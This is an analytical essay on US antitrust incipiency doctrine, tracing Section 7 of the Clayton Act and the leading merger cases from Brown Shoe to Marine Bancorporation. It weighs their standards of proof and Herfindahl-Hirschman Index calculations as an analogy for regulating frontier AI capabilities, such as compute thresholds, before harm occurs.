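# Antitrust incipiency standards as a model for regulating frontier AI before harm occurs

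## What it means for a law to act on a tendency toward harm

Antitrust law protects competition between firms. In the United States, one of its main provisions, Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, bans a merger when the result "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Under that wording, a court can block a merger before any customer has paid a higher price. Lawyers call this an incipiency standard, a legal test that prohibits conduct for its tendency toward harm before the harm has occurred.

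A similar problem of timing arises with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could help a criminal shut down a hospital's network. May the law stop a developer from building or releasing that model because the capability tends toward harm, before anyone has been harmed? US judges have spent more than a century deciding when a merger that has hurt no one is dangerous enough to forbid, and their decisions are the longest available record on this kind of question. Those decisions concern markets, however, so they apply to AI only by analogy, and the analogy is stronger in some respects than in others.

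### Two statutes and two thresholds

The Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust law, already covered some conduct that had not yet caused harm. Its second section makes it a felony to monopolise a trade or attempt to do so. Under the U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2011), a corporation can be fined up to $100 million and an individual imprisoned for up to ten years. An attempt is by definition unfinished, so the older law, like the newer one, can apply before the damage is done. The two differ in how near to harm a firm must come and in what else a plaintiff must prove.

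Since 1905, the Supreme Court has required a "dangerous probability" of success for attempted monopolisation. *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993) shows what proving this takes. Shirley and Larry McQuillan distributed products made of sorbothane, a shock-absorbing polymer, until the manufacturer cut them off. They won at trial, where the instructions let the jury infer both the intent to monopolise and the danger of success from the defendants' unfair conduct alone. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a plaintiff must show anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of achieving monopoly power. Proving that probability requires evidence about the market and the defendant's strength in it.

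Section 7 drops most of this. Its text concerns the effect of an acquisition and doesn't mention intent. *Incipiency* (Steuer, 2019) traces this wording to a bargain in Congress. The original bill made it a crime to buy another company if the effect "is" to end competition or substantially reduce it. The Senate rejected the criminal penalty but lowered the threshold of proof by changing "is" to "may be". The conference committee then combined the Senate's "may be" with the House's "substantially".

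This trade-off is relevant to AI, though Steuer does not make the connection. A law based on attempted monopolisation would require a regulator to prove that a developer intended harm. It would miss most of the harms people worry about from frontier models, which are likely to come from users or accidents. A law based on Section 7 would require proof only of a model's probable effect.

The 1914 version applied only to purchases of stock, so firms bought each other's assets instead. In 1950 Congress extended the section to asset purchases and made clear that it also covers mergers between firms that do not compete directly. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers both stock and assets and keeps the words "may be" and "tend to".

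In *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law*, Lande, Newman and Slaughter (2025) consulted four dictionaries of the period and concluded that "may be" requires more than a theoretical possibility but less than "more likely than not". Courts usually speak of a reasonable probability, which falls within that range. But the Supreme Court's early reading suggests a higher threshold. In *Standard Fashion v. Magrane-Houston* (1922), a case on a neighbouring section with the same wording, it excluded the "mere possibility" of harm, as Steuer recounts, and described the forbidden agreements as those that would "probably lessen competition". So the words alone do not settle whether the law can act when harm is less likely than not. Lande and colleagues quote the legal scholar Derek Bok, who doubted in 1960 that anyone could sensibly put a percentage on an event as singular as a merger. That doubt seems to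 apply more strongly to a future cyberattack carried out with a model nobody has released yet.

Lande and colleagues also read "tend" broadly, as any movement toward monopoly. Judges have barely addressed the question. All 26 opinions the three found in federal merger cases from 2010 to 2020 rested on the clause about lessening competition, not the one about tending to monopoly. Their article is in part an effort to revive the second clause, and one of the three, Slaughter, was a serving commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. The article is best read as an account of what the text permits rather than what courts do.

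### Five readings of incipiency

Congress never explained what it meant by stopping monopoly in its incipiency. In *The Merger Incipiency Doctrine and the Importance of "Redundant" Competitors*, Carstensen and Lande (2018) examined 138 federal court decisions and 49 Federal Trade Commission decisions and found none that explains why the doctrine serves the public. The decisions support at least five readings of the doctrine.

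In the simplest sense, a law that acts on a tendency toward harm covers small harms. The Sherman Act covered mergers that led to monopoly or close to it, and Congress wanted to cover lesser reductions in competition as well. The Federal Trade Commission had warned in 1948 that a large company can grow through a series of purchases, each too small for the Sherman Act to cover.

A court may also stop a merger because it would trigger others. A deal that is harmless alone can frighten rivals into merging too, until a few firms hold the whole market. Carstensen and Lande give an example from 1986, when Coca-Cola announced a purchase of Dr Pepper soon after Pepsi announced that it wanted Seven-Up, though neither deal went through. Coca-Cola admitted that an internal memo had proposed its bid partly to thwart Pepsi's.

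The word "may" in Section 7 also lowers the required likelihood of harm, but not its required size. A federal appeals court said in 1974 that plaintiffs rely on Section 7 because it has the lower standard of proof.

On a fourth reading, a judge can block a merger now, even if it removes no existing competition, because the firms are expected to compete later. Suppose two firms sell related products that do not compete today, but reliable evidence indicates that the products will converge in three to six years. The judge could block their merger.

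Carstensen and Lande restate the doctrine in terms of mistakes. A false positive, or Type I error, stops something that would have been harmless, and a false negative, or Type II error, allows something that turns out to be harmful. They also count litigation costs, delay and unpredictability as a loss, which they call Type III error. Error-cost analysis means choosing a rule by comparing all these losses. They read the incipiency standard as an instruction to lean toward false positives. They suggest that Congress might have accepted this in merger law and not elsewhere because a mistake under the Sherman Act can mean criminal punishment or the break-up of a working company, while mistakes about mergers usually do less damage.

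These readings overlap, and Carstensen and Lande present them as similar ways of understanding one doctrine, but they require different evidence. A regulator that insists on strong proof of a harm five years off and one that accepts weak proof of a grave harm next month would both be acting early. People who want AI law to "act before harm" may have any of the five readings in mind. The table gives an AI counterpart for each, as an illustration that does not come from any antitrust source. A capability evaluation, mentioned in the table, is a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

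| Reading in merger law | Illustration for AI |
|---|---|
| Small harms count | A regulator blocks a model that makes skilled attackers only slightly faster at breaking into networks. |
| A merger can feed a trend | A regulator blocks a release that is safe in itself because rival developers would respond by cutting short their own safety tests. |
| A lower probability suffices | A regulator acts when it judges serious misuse to be a real prospect but less likely than not. |
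| The court looks further ahead | A regulator weighs what a model will be able to do in two years, once other people have attached better tools to it. |
| The law errs toward false positives | When capability evaluations conflict, the developer must hold the model back, although some models held back this way would have done no harm. |

The trend reading is probably the hardest to defend in either field, because the party before the court is held responsible for choices that others have yet to make. Writers on AI do report such a trend, however. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper on antitrust and AI safety, describes leading developers competing so hard that they may sacrifice safety to get the next product out.

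### Putting a number on a tendency

A judge cannot observe a tendency directly. Merger law deals with this by measuring concentration, on the theory that a market with few large sellers is more likely to see prices rise. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms. The Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page takes a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

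30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A single firm with the whole market would score 10,000, the maximum. If the two smaller firms merge, the market has shares of 30, 30 and 40 percent, and the HHI rises by 800 to 3,400. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* always raises the HHI by 2*ab*, because their contribution goes from *a*² + *b*² to (*a* + *b*)². In the example, 2 × 20 × 20 = 800. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), one of the Supreme Court's main merger cases, the two banks held roughly 15 and 20 percent, and the same formula gives a rise of about 600.

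Because the HHI can be calculated, enforcers can attach a legal consequence to it. Under the federal agencies' 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume a merger illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, according to *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. In a market already above 1,800, a firm with an 8 percent share buying one with 7 percent would meet both conditions, since the merger would raise the HHI by 2 × 8 × 7 = 112. Global Legal Post reported that the second Trump administration kept these guidelines.

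Any such line is partly a matter of choice. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, was among the first to propose one. He told Congress in 1912 that a combination controlling more than 40 percent of an industry should count as unreasonable unless it could prove otherwise. In a memorandum that Carstensen and Lande reproduce, he conceded that the percentage had to be "more or less arbitrary".

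AI law uses a similar line, the compute threshold, which is the number of training operations above which a rule covers a model. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 operations, and other laws use 10^26. Like an HHI threshold, a compute threshold triggers a legal duty or power based on something measurable. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, much as merging firms can calculate their HHI before they sign.

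Compute thresholds resemble the HHI thresholds used in merger review only loosely. HHI measures market structure, which a merger changes directly. Compute is an input, and how much damage a model can cause also depends on its data, its training methods and the tools users add. Capability evaluations measure the danger more directly, but they require a model to test, so they come later than a count of planned operations.

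### Limits of the analogy

Antitrust exists to protect competition. In *Spectrum Sports*, the Supreme Court said the Sherman Act's purpose is to protect the public "from the failure of the market". A model that helps people build weapons can be sold in a perfectly competitive market, and Section 7 of the Clayton Act as written would give a court no basis to act against it. Section 7's method could be applied to such harms only through a new statute.

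Antitrust law can even get in the way of safety. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, treats competition as the test of legality and notes that engineers' professional standards are not exempt from antitrust scrutiny. Agreements among competitors not to make certain products are usually illegal outright. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, applies this to a joint pause in AI development, which it describes as perhaps the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

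Carstensen and Lande offer the best available defence of incipiency. They argue that since nobody knows exactly how many competitors a market needs, enforcers should keep at least one more than their best estimate, as insurance against error and bad luck. But if racing between AI developers is itself dangerous, keeping an extra developer would add to the danger, and their rule would be wrong for AI. The principle behind the rule, that people who cannot locate a threshold precisely should leave a margin, might still hold.

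A merger is also a single transaction between known firms. The U.S. Code generally requires both sides to file notice and wait before closing if the deal would leave the buyer with more than $200 million of the target's stock and assets, a threshold adjusted yearly. Enforcers therefore know who is buying what and can review the deal before it closes. The development of dangerous AI capabilities may offer no comparable point for review. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to regulating model by model because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so the risk does not come from any one model. The contrast with mergers has limits, though. Congress in 1950 was worried about companies that grew through many small purchases, none of which mattered much alone, and a large training run or public release is at least an event with a date and an owner.

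No court decision, statute or article appears to have applied the incipiency standard to dangerous AI capabilities. Several authors have instead discussed preventive action to protect competition in AI markets. Skrmetti (Tennessee's attorney general) and Frazier want regulators to invoke the Clayton Act's preventive purpose against acquisitions of AI start-ups, so that a few firms do not absorb their future rivals as the social media companies did. *Synthetic futures and competition law* argues that competition authorities should apply the precautionary principle, which permits action under uncertainty, to generative AI before the damage to markets becomes irreversible. Barnett (2026) criticises such pre-emptive intervention in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*. Barnett argues that the partnerships that worry regulators mostly reflect an efficient division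 of labour, in which large platforms supply money and computing power to the developers who build the models.

All of these concern market power. Kolt (2024) instead addresses physical and social dangers that the article calls algorithmic black swans, which are large-scale harms to things like critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Kolt wants developers to deal with these harms in advance and compares AI development to civil engineering, where nobody commissions a "safe bridge" because safety is already part of building a bridge.

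## How courts blocked mergers on a tendency, 1962 to 1973

Judges worked out how to apply Section 7 in a short series of cases in the 1960s. At the time, appeals in the federal government's civil antitrust suits went directly from the trial court to the Supreme Court, so the justices shaped merger law with little input from the appeals courts. They ruled against mergers between shoe companies, banks, grocers and brewers, sometimes when the merged firm would have held less than a tenth of its market.

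### Shoes and the "rising tide"

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States* (1962) set the pattern. Brown made about 4 percent of the country's shoes, and Kinney ran the largest chain of family shoe stores but accounted for 1.6 percent of the pairs sold nationally. The government sued in 1955 to stop the two from merging. In 1956 the trial judge let them merge on condition that they keep their businesses separate, but later ruled for the government and ordered Brown to give up Kinney. The Supreme Court upheld that order.

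In *Brown Shoe*, Chief Justice Earl Warren began with what Congress had meant when it rewrote Section 7 in 1950. Members had introduced sixteen bills to amend the section between 1943 and 1949 and held three rounds of hearings, yet they never defined "substantially" or named a market share that would be too large. Warren concluded that Congress had mainly feared a "rising tide of economic concentration". A House committee had calculated that the companies that disappeared through mergers between 1940 and 1947 owned assets equal to 5.5 percent of the manufacturing total. The fear may have been exaggerated. While Congress was considering the bill, two economists published a study concluding that those mergers had done little to raise concentration, and two others at the Federal Trade Commission later accepted that conclusion. Justice Potter Stewart pointed this out in a dissent four years after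 *Brown Shoe*.

Warren concluded that Congress wanted judges to act before concentration "gathered momentum", under a test easier to meet than the Sherman Act's. Congress did not want to stop small firms from combining against larger rivals, or a healthy company from buying a failing one. He wrote that Congress was concerned with "probabilities, not certainties", and that nobody had sought a law against "ephemeral possibilities". He relied on a Senate committee report that contrasted a "mere possibility" with a "reasonable probability". "Reasonable probability" became the standard under Section 7, though neither the senators nor Warren put a number on it.

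Warren's prediction for the shoe merger rested largely on how Brown had treated the companies it had already bought. Wohl, which ran shoe departments inside department stores, bought 12.8 percent of its shoes from Brown before Brown acquired it in 1951 and 32.6 percent by 1955. Warren expected Brown to push its shoes into Kinney's stores in the same way, which would close those stores to other manufacturers. Kinney bought nothing from Brown at the time of the merger, but by 1957 Brown was already its largest outside supplier, with 7.9 percent of its needs.

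Kinney sold too few shoes for that loss to decide the case, so Warren turned to the trend. Large manufacturers were buying up retailers, and Brown had gone from no shops in 1950 to 845 in 1956. The number of independent shoe manufacturers had fallen from 1,077 in 1947 to 970 in 1954. Brown replied that an industry with so many firms was plainly competitive. Warren answered that the remaining competition did not protect a merger if the industry was heading toward oligopoly, a market that a few sellers dominate.

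Brown and Kinney also competed with each other as retailers. The Supreme Court treated each city of more than 10,000 people where both had stores as a separate market, and in some of them the shares were large. In Dodge City, Kansas, Kinney had 23.3 percent of women's shoe sales and Brown 34.4 percent. Measured by the HHI, which judges did not use then, the merger raised concentration there by 2 × 23.3 × 34.4, or about 1,600 points. In Milwaukee, where the shares were 5.9 and 0.3 percent, the rise was about 4 points. Warren found probable harm in the overwhelming majority of the cities without distinguishing large increases in concentration from small ones.

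Chief Justice Warren reasoned that even a small share could be too much because of the precedent it would set. If the Court allowed a merger that gave Brown 5 percent of a market, it "might be required to approve" similar mergers by Brown's competitors. Those mergers would produce the oligopoly Congress feared, and they would be difficult to dissolve once approved.

Taken literally, Warren's argument is weaker than it sounds. If every seller in a city reached 5 percent and stopped there, the city would have twenty sellers and an HHI of 500, far below the 1,800 at which the agencies now start to presume harm. The danger would come from mergers that went beyond 5 percent, and the Court could have blocked those later. But Warren was right that a court must treat like cases alike, so approving one merger means approving others like it. An AI regulator would face similar pressure. If it let one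 developer release a model with a given skill at breaking into networks, it could hardly refuse a rival whose model was equally skilled.

The Court also accepted imprecise evidence. The trial judge had studied retail competition in detail only in St. Louis, where Kinney had no stores, though he heard witnesses from at least 40 cities where the companies did operate. The government had converted sales in dollars into pairs of shoes, with an error that its experts put at up to 6 percent. Brown objected to both, but Warren accepted them, writing that precision in detail mattered less than an accurate broad picture. In a footnote he quoted a government committee's warning that insisting on certainty would replace the words "may be", which Congress had put in the law in 1914, with "is".

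Warren acknowledged that the ruling might cost shoppers money. Chains that belonged to manufacturers could undersell independent shops, and he wrote that the Act protects "competition, not competitors". But he also thought Congress had foreseen "occasional higher costs and prices" and had chosen to protect small, locally owned businesses anyway. The Court in *Brown Shoe* therefore tolerated false positives partly to protect small firms, a goal with no obvious counterpart in the case for controlling dangerous AI capabilities.

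### Banks and a presumption at 30 percent

*Brown Shoe* gave judges many factors to weigh but did not rank them. A year later, in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), Justice William Brennan offered a simpler test for large mergers. Philadelphia National and Girard were the second and third largest of 42 commercial banks in the Philadelphia area. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, approved their merger although the Attorney General and two banking agencies had advised that it would harm competition. The Justice Department sued the next day. The trial judge sided with the banks, finding no reasonable probability of harm and some benefit to the local economy. The Supreme Court reversed, six to two, according to Applied Antitrust's *Horizontal Mergers*, a set of teaching notes on the leading cases.

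Brennan's rule covered a merger that gave one firm an "undue percentage share" of the market and significantly increased concentration. Such a merger, he wrote, is "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially that it must be enjoined", unless evidence clearly shows otherwise. Lawyers call this the structural presumption. Once the government showed that a merger met both conditions, the judge presumed it unlawful and the firms had to prove it harmless. The government did not need elaborate proof of how the market worked or of the merger's probable effects.

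The merged bank would have held about 36 percent of the area's banking assets. Brennan lowered this to "at least 30%" to allow for gaps in the data, such as business that outside banks did in Philadelphia, and said he was sure that 30 percent was a threat. He declined to specify the lowest share that would be a threat. Economists and lawyers he cited had proposed lines at 20 or 25 percent, and he added that a merger below 30 percent might still be illegal.

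The rise in the HHI can also be calculated from the opinion. The two largest banks, First Pennsylvania and Philadelphia National, held 44 percent between them before the merger, and the top two would have held 59 percent after it. The 15-point difference is Girard's share, and subtracting it from the merged bank's 36 percent leaves 21 percent for Philadelphia National. The rise is then 2 × 21 × 15 = 630 points, close to Carstensen and Lande's rounded figure of 600. If both shares are reduced proportionally to total Brennan's cautious 30 percent, the rise is still about 440. On either figure, the merger would be presumptively illegal under the 2023 guidelines.

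Brennan gave several reasons for wanting a simple test. Section 7 requires a prediction, and the economic facts behind the prediction are "both complex and elusive". Businesses plan better when they can tell in advance what the law will allow. He also feared that too broad an economic inquiry would defeat what Congress intended, presumably because cases would drag on without stopping mergers. A legislator could give the same reasons for a bright line in AI law. But Brennan also relied on what he described as common ground among most economists, that competition is likely to be greatest where there are many sellers and none is large. A presumption in AI law would need similar agreement about what its own trigger indicates.

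The duty to rebut the presumption "clearly" was hard to meet. Bank officers testified that competition would stay vigorous, but Brennan gave this little weight because they offered no concrete reasons. The banks said unhappy customers could turn to 40 other banks. Brennan replied that customers have some alternative in every market short of monopoly, and that the law should not wait while 10, 20 or 30 more banks disappeared. The banks said they needed to merge to follow their customers to the suburbs, and he answered that they could open branches there. He also rejected the argument that Philadelphia needed a bigger bank to compete with New York for large loans.

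Brennan cited incipiency as a reason to look ahead to market conditions after the merger. Carstensen and Lande regard the reference as largely dictum, a remark the Court did not need for its decision, because a merger this large would draw a challenge even under a much less cautious standard. The case shifted the risk of uncertainty to the merging firms, which lose when the evidence about a large merger is unclear.

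### Groceries in Los Angeles

In *United States v. Von's Grocery Co.* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court sharply lowered the market share at which it would rule a merger illegal. Von's and Shopping Bag were the third and sixth largest grocery chains in Los Angeles by sales in 1958. The government sued on 25 March 1960. Three days later the trial judge declined to intervene, and Von's immediately took over Shopping Bag. Together they had 7.5 percent of the city's grocery sales. Richard Posner, later a prominent judge, argued the case for the government. According to Carstensen and Lande, he had apparently drafted the *Philadelphia National Bank* test as a law clerk.

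Justice Hugo Black relied on a trend instead of that test. The number of owners running a single grocery store in Los Angeles had fallen from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961, and larger chains had been buying smaller ones. He thought Congress feared that such a market would "slowly but inevitably gravitate" to domination by a few giants. The trial judge had found that concentration was falling, but Black answered that the number of separate competitors mattered instead, and it had fallen too. The companies argued that the market had been competitive before the merger and had remained so since. Black wrote that this was no defence because Section 7 concerns future effects on competition. The Court ordered Von's to sell Shopping Bag without delay, six years after Von's had bought it.

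Carstensen and Lande put the rise in the HHI at less than 20 points, citing the shares in Justice Byron White's concurring opinion. White gave Von's 4.7 percent and Shopping Bag 4.2 percent in 1958, which makes the rise 2 × 4.7 × 4.2, or about 39 points. Without the doubling the result is 19.7, so the two scholars may have left out the factor of two. In 1960 the firms had 7.5 percent between them and, as Stewart reported, neither had more than 5 percent. Those figures give a rise of between 25 points, if the shares were 5 and 2.5 percent, and about 28, if they were equal. The error doesn't change Carstensen and Lande's point, because they put the market's total HHI at under 300, a level that no current guideline would treat as a concern.

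Stewart, joined by Justice John Marshall Harlan, accused the majority of a "counting-of-heads game" and said nearly every other measure pointed the opposite way. The share of Safeway, the market leader, had dropped from 14 to 8 percent between 1948 and 1958, and that of the top two chains from 21 to 14 percent. The combined share of the top 20 had risen from 44 to 57 percent, but seven of those 20 had not existed as chains in 1948. From 1953 to 1962, 173 new chains appeared in the city and 119 ceased to operate as chains. Stewart argued that small shops had closed because customers now had cars and preferred supermarkets. He added that mergers could not easily explain the decline in small shops, since none of the acquisitions Black listed involved a company with only one store.

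Stewart also questioned how much the two companies competed. Von's stores were mostly in the south and west of the city and Shopping Bag's in the north and east, and a government test of how far shoppers would drive suggested that slightly more than half of the stores were too far apart to compete. He calculated that the merger removed competition for less than 1 percent of the area's grocery sales. He warned that a rule this strict could backfire, because people may be slower to open shops if they know they cannot later sell them to a competitor.

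Because Von's had already taken over Shopping Bag, the Court had an unusual chance to compare its prediction with what had happened. The trial judge found no evidence that competition had suffered in the more than four years since the merger. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because a company with a lawsuit pending has good reason not to raise prices. Still, the majority treated the finding as irrelevant. Stewart wrote in dissent that the only consistency he could find in the Court's Section 7 cases was that "the Government always wins".

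Stewart's most technical objection concerned the word "incipiency". In 1914 and again in 1950, Senate committees had used it for monopolies and other restraints of the kind the Sherman Act forbids. Section 7 was meant to catch these early by stopping mergers that would probably lessen competition. Stewart wrote that the Court first applied "incipiency" to the lessening of competition as well in *Brown Shoe*. A judge who follows that usage acts at an early stage of what is already an early stage, which makes it hard to say when action comes too early. Stewart thought the Court had replaced a reasonable probability of harm with "bare conjecture".

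White joined the majority but tried to limit the ruling. He read it as not outlawing every merger that produced a 7.5 percent share. He would have condemned a merger involving one of the leading firms where the number of sellers was falling and the top eight held more than 40 percent of sales, unless the companies offered special proof. Stewart dismissed this as an after-the-fact justification.

### Beer, bleach and the five readings

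In the same term, the Court allowed a challenge to a merger with an even smaller national market share in *United States v. Pabst Brewing Co.* Pabst was the country's tenth-largest brewer when it bought Blatz, the eighteenth-largest, in 1958, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion. Together they had about 4.5 percent of national beer sales, so the merger could not have raised the national HHI by more than about 10 points, although their share in Wisconsin was about 24 percent. The Supreme Court reinstated the case after the trial judge had dismissed it. Stewart had argued in *Von's* that cars and supermarkets, rather than mergers, explained the decline in small grocers. Carstensen and Lande quote a direct answer from the *Pabst* litigation, that a trend toward concentration is highly relevant "whatever its causes".

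*FTC v. Procter & Gamble* (1967) involved companies that did not compete. Procter & Gamble, which sold soap and detergent but no bleach, had bought Clorox, the leading maker of household bleach. The Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order to undo the purchase, partly because Procter might otherwise have entered the bleach market itself. The Court required no proof that Procter had misused its position, reasoning that waiting for actual anticompetitive practices would defeat the policy of stopping them in their incipiency.

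The justices never separated the five readings of incipiency, so their opinions do not fit neatly into them. Carstensen and Lande, for example, cite *Von's* for both the trend reading and the forward-looking one. The table lists the readings that mattered most in each case, and the HHI figures are calculated from the market shares in the cases.

| Case | Combined share | Rise in HHI | Main readings |
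|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown Shoe* (1962) | 5 to 58 percent of women's shoes, by city | About 4 to 1,600 | Small harms count; a merger can feed a trend; a lower probability suffices |
| *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) | 36 percent, which the Court cut to at least 30 | About 630, or 440 on the lower figure | A lower probability suffices; the court looks further ahead |
| *Von's* (1966) | 7.5 percent in 1960 | 25 to 28 | A merger can feed a trend; the court looks further ahead |
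| *Pabst* (1966) | About 4.5 percent nationally | At most about 10 | A merger can feed a trend |
| *Procter & Gamble* (1967) | No shared product | 0 | A lower probability suffices; the court looks further ahead |

None of the justices described incipiency as a choice between kinds of error, which is the fifth reading. Warren came closest when he accepted higher prices to keep markets fragmented.

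### From cases to numbers

In May 1968 the Justice Department published its first Merger Guidelines, which told companies which mergers it would ordinarily challenge. Donald Turner, the head of its Antitrust Division, had been a law professor when he co-wrote the book that proposed a 20 percent threshold, which Brennan cited in 1963.

The guidelines used pairs of market shares. Where the four largest firms held about 75 percent of the market or more, the Department would ordinarily challenge a firm with 4 percent buying another with 4 percent, one with 10 percent buying one with 2, or one with 15 percent buying one with 1. In less concentrated markets, the pairs ran from 5 percent buying 5 percent to 25 percent buying 1 percent. The smallest mergers on these lists raise the HHI by 30 to 90 points, all less than the increase of more than 100 that today's guidelines require.

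A separate rule covered trends. If the combined share of the largest firms, up to the top eight, had grown by about 7 points over roughly the past five to ten years, the Department would ordinarily challenge any of them that tried to buy a company with a share of 2 percent or more. The grocers in *Von's*, with shares of 4.7 and 4.2 percent, fell just short of the threshold of 5 percent each, but their merger nearly met the trend rule. By White's figures, the top eight chains' share of sales rose 7.2 points between 1948 and 1958, from 33.7 to 40.9 percent, though that period began slightly too early to satisfy the rule exactly. Turner's department had turned Black's general worry about a trend into a test that companies could apply before signing a deal.

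The guidelines made the law more predictable but did not explain why early action serves the public, and Carstensen and Lande found no court decision that does. They searched decisions since 1962 that used both "merger" and "incipiency", so they could have missed an opinion that justified early action without using both words. The leading cases contain only fragments of a justification, such as Warren's remark that approved mergers are hard to dissolve and Brennan's refusal to wait until dozens more banks had disappeared. Half a century later, Carstensen and Lande offered their own justification, that spare competitors are insurance against error. Without an agreed purpose, judges had no principled way to decide when a tendency was too slight to matter, and in 1974 the Supreme Court began to demand stronger proof.

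## How courts and agencies came to demand stronger proof

In 1974 the Supreme Court began to rule against the government in merger cases, partly because the justices had changed. Four justices whom President Nixon had appointed since 1969 joined Potter Stewart, who had dissented in *Von's*, to form the majority in that year's two most important merger decisions. The new majority scrutinized the government's evidence more closely than earlier majorities had.

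### Coal that customers had already bought

In March 1974, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.*, which concerned the merger of two Illinois coal producers. Material Service, which owned the Freeman coal company, had taken over United Electric in 1959, and General Dynamics later bought Material Service. The government offered the kind of statistics that had helped it win cases in the 1960s. The two largest producers' share of Illinois coal had risen from 37.8 percent in 1957 to 52.9 percent in 1967, while the number of producers had fallen from 144 to 39. Freeman and United Electric had 15.1 and 8.1 percent of the state's output in 1959, so the merger raised the HHI by 2 × 15.1 × 8.1, or about 245 points, around nine times the rise in *Von's*.

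Stewart, now writing for the majority, agreed that these figures would have been enough under the earlier decisions if there were nothing else to consider, but he still ruled for the companies. Judges treat market share, a measure of past sales, as a forecast because a firm that has recently sold a lot can usually keep doing so. Stewart thought that assumption was sound for groceries and beer, where customers know the brand and the firm already has distribution in place.

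It failed for coal because of how customers bought coal. By 1968 electric utilities burned 59 percent of the country's coal, up from about 16 percent in 1947, and they bought nearly all of it under long-term contracts at prices fixed in advance. A mine's current output mostly reflected deals its owner had made years before. To compete for new contracts, a producer needed coal in the ground that it had not yet promised to anyone. United Electric had very little. It ranked fifth among Illinois producers by output but tenth by reserves, and it held less than 1 percent of the reserves in Illinois, Indiana and western Kentucky. Since 1948 it had opened three mines and exhausted four.

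Some of this evidence dated from after the merger. Judges usually distrust such evidence because a company facing a lawsuit can behave well until the trial is over. Stewart accepted it because it showed that United Electric was unable to compete for new contracts, not just unwilling. A similar distinction could matter for AI, though that is an inference from the case and not something antitrust lawyers have argued. A released model may have caused no harm so far only because nobody has tried to misuse it. Good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skill would be much stronger than the absence of harm. Compute thresholds also depend on an assumption like the one Stewart questioned, because they use the size of a training run to predict what the model will be able to do.

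The structural presumption survived *General Dynamics*. Stewart repeated Warren's statement in *Brown Shoe* that market shares are the "primary index of market power", and the companies needed more than three weeks of testimony to overcome the presumption. But after 1974 merging firms knew that they could win by disputing what the government's market-share figures measured.

### A bank that might have come to Spokane

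Three months later, in *United States v. Marine Bancorporation, Inc.* (1974), the government asked the Supreme Court to protect competition that did not yet exist. National Bank of Commerce, a large Seattle bank, wanted to buy Washington Trust, a medium-sized bank in Spokane, at the other end of the state. Neither had an office in the other's city. Spokane's three largest banking organisations held about 92 percent of the city's deposits, which puts the HHI at roughly 3,140, but the purchase would not have raised it because it would only have changed who owned Washington Trust.

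The government argued that if the Seattle bank could not buy Washington Trust, it would enter Spokane some other way and compete harder because it would have to start small. It also argued that Spokane's banks already competed harder for fear that the Seattle bank might enter, and that Washington Trust might itself grow into a rival elsewhere in the state. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for five justices, asked for evidence of all three claims.

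On the main argument, he required the government to show that the Seattle bank had another feasible way into Spokane and that entering that way offered a "substantial likelihood" of making the market less concentrated or bringing some other significant benefit. State law made both hard to prove. A Washington bank could not open a new branch in a city where other banks operated, and if it bought a small bank there, it could not add branches to it. The record also showed that another Seattle bank, which belonged to one of the country's largest bank holding companies, had bought a small Spokane bank in 1964 and held 2.2 percent of the city's deposits eight years later.

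The other arguments had even less support. The only hard evidence that Spokane's bankers feared the Seattle bank was a 1962 memorandum by one of the Seattle bank's own officers. In 70 years, Washington Trust had never opened a branch outside the Spokane area.

Government lawyers also warned that this merger and others it would trigger could leave a few large banks facing each other across the whole state. This was the trend reading of incipiency, which Warren and Black had accepted in the 1960s. Powell quoted Warren's own distinction against it, placing the prediction much closer to "ephemeral possibilities" than to "probabilities" because the government had offered essentially no evidence for it. He did accept the concentration figures as enough to show that Spokane's market was uncompetitive unless the banks proved otherwise, which they failed to do. The government still lost because it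 had only conjecture about how the market would change.

Justice Byron White, who had voted with the government in *Von's*, dissented in *United States v. Marine Bancorporation, Inc.* (1974). He thought the majority was rewriting the law and complained that the Court "dramatically escalates the burden" of proving a merger unlawful. He had a point about the practical effect, because proof of what a company would have done without the merger is rare, as Justice Powell acknowledged for the majority, and the company holds most of the evidence about its own plans. But the government had lost seven similar bank cases in the lower courts as well as this one, and the legal barriers to entry were real. Powell left open whether the government's main theory could ever succeed, and the Court has not returned to the question.

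### Four makers of a gasoline additive

The Federal Trade Commission also had Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which seemed better suited to early action. Section 5 bans "unfair methods of competition", a phrase Congress left undefined because it expected businesses to keep inventing new abuses. Courts had agreed that the Commission could use it against incipient violations of the Sherman and Clayton Acts, but in *Du Pont v. FTC* (1984), the federal appeals court in New York limited that power.

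The case concerned lead compounds that refiners added to gasoline to stop engines knocking. Only four companies made them in the United States. Du Pont had 38.4 percent of the market in 1974, Ethyl 33.5, PPG 16.2 and Nalco 11.8, an HHI of about 3,000. The Commission objected to three practices that each had adopted separately: quoting a price that included delivery, promising customers that nobody else would get a lower price, and giving longer notice of price increases than their contracts required. It did not accuse the companies of agreeing on prices, but it thought these practices made it easier for them to follow each other's prices without discussing them.

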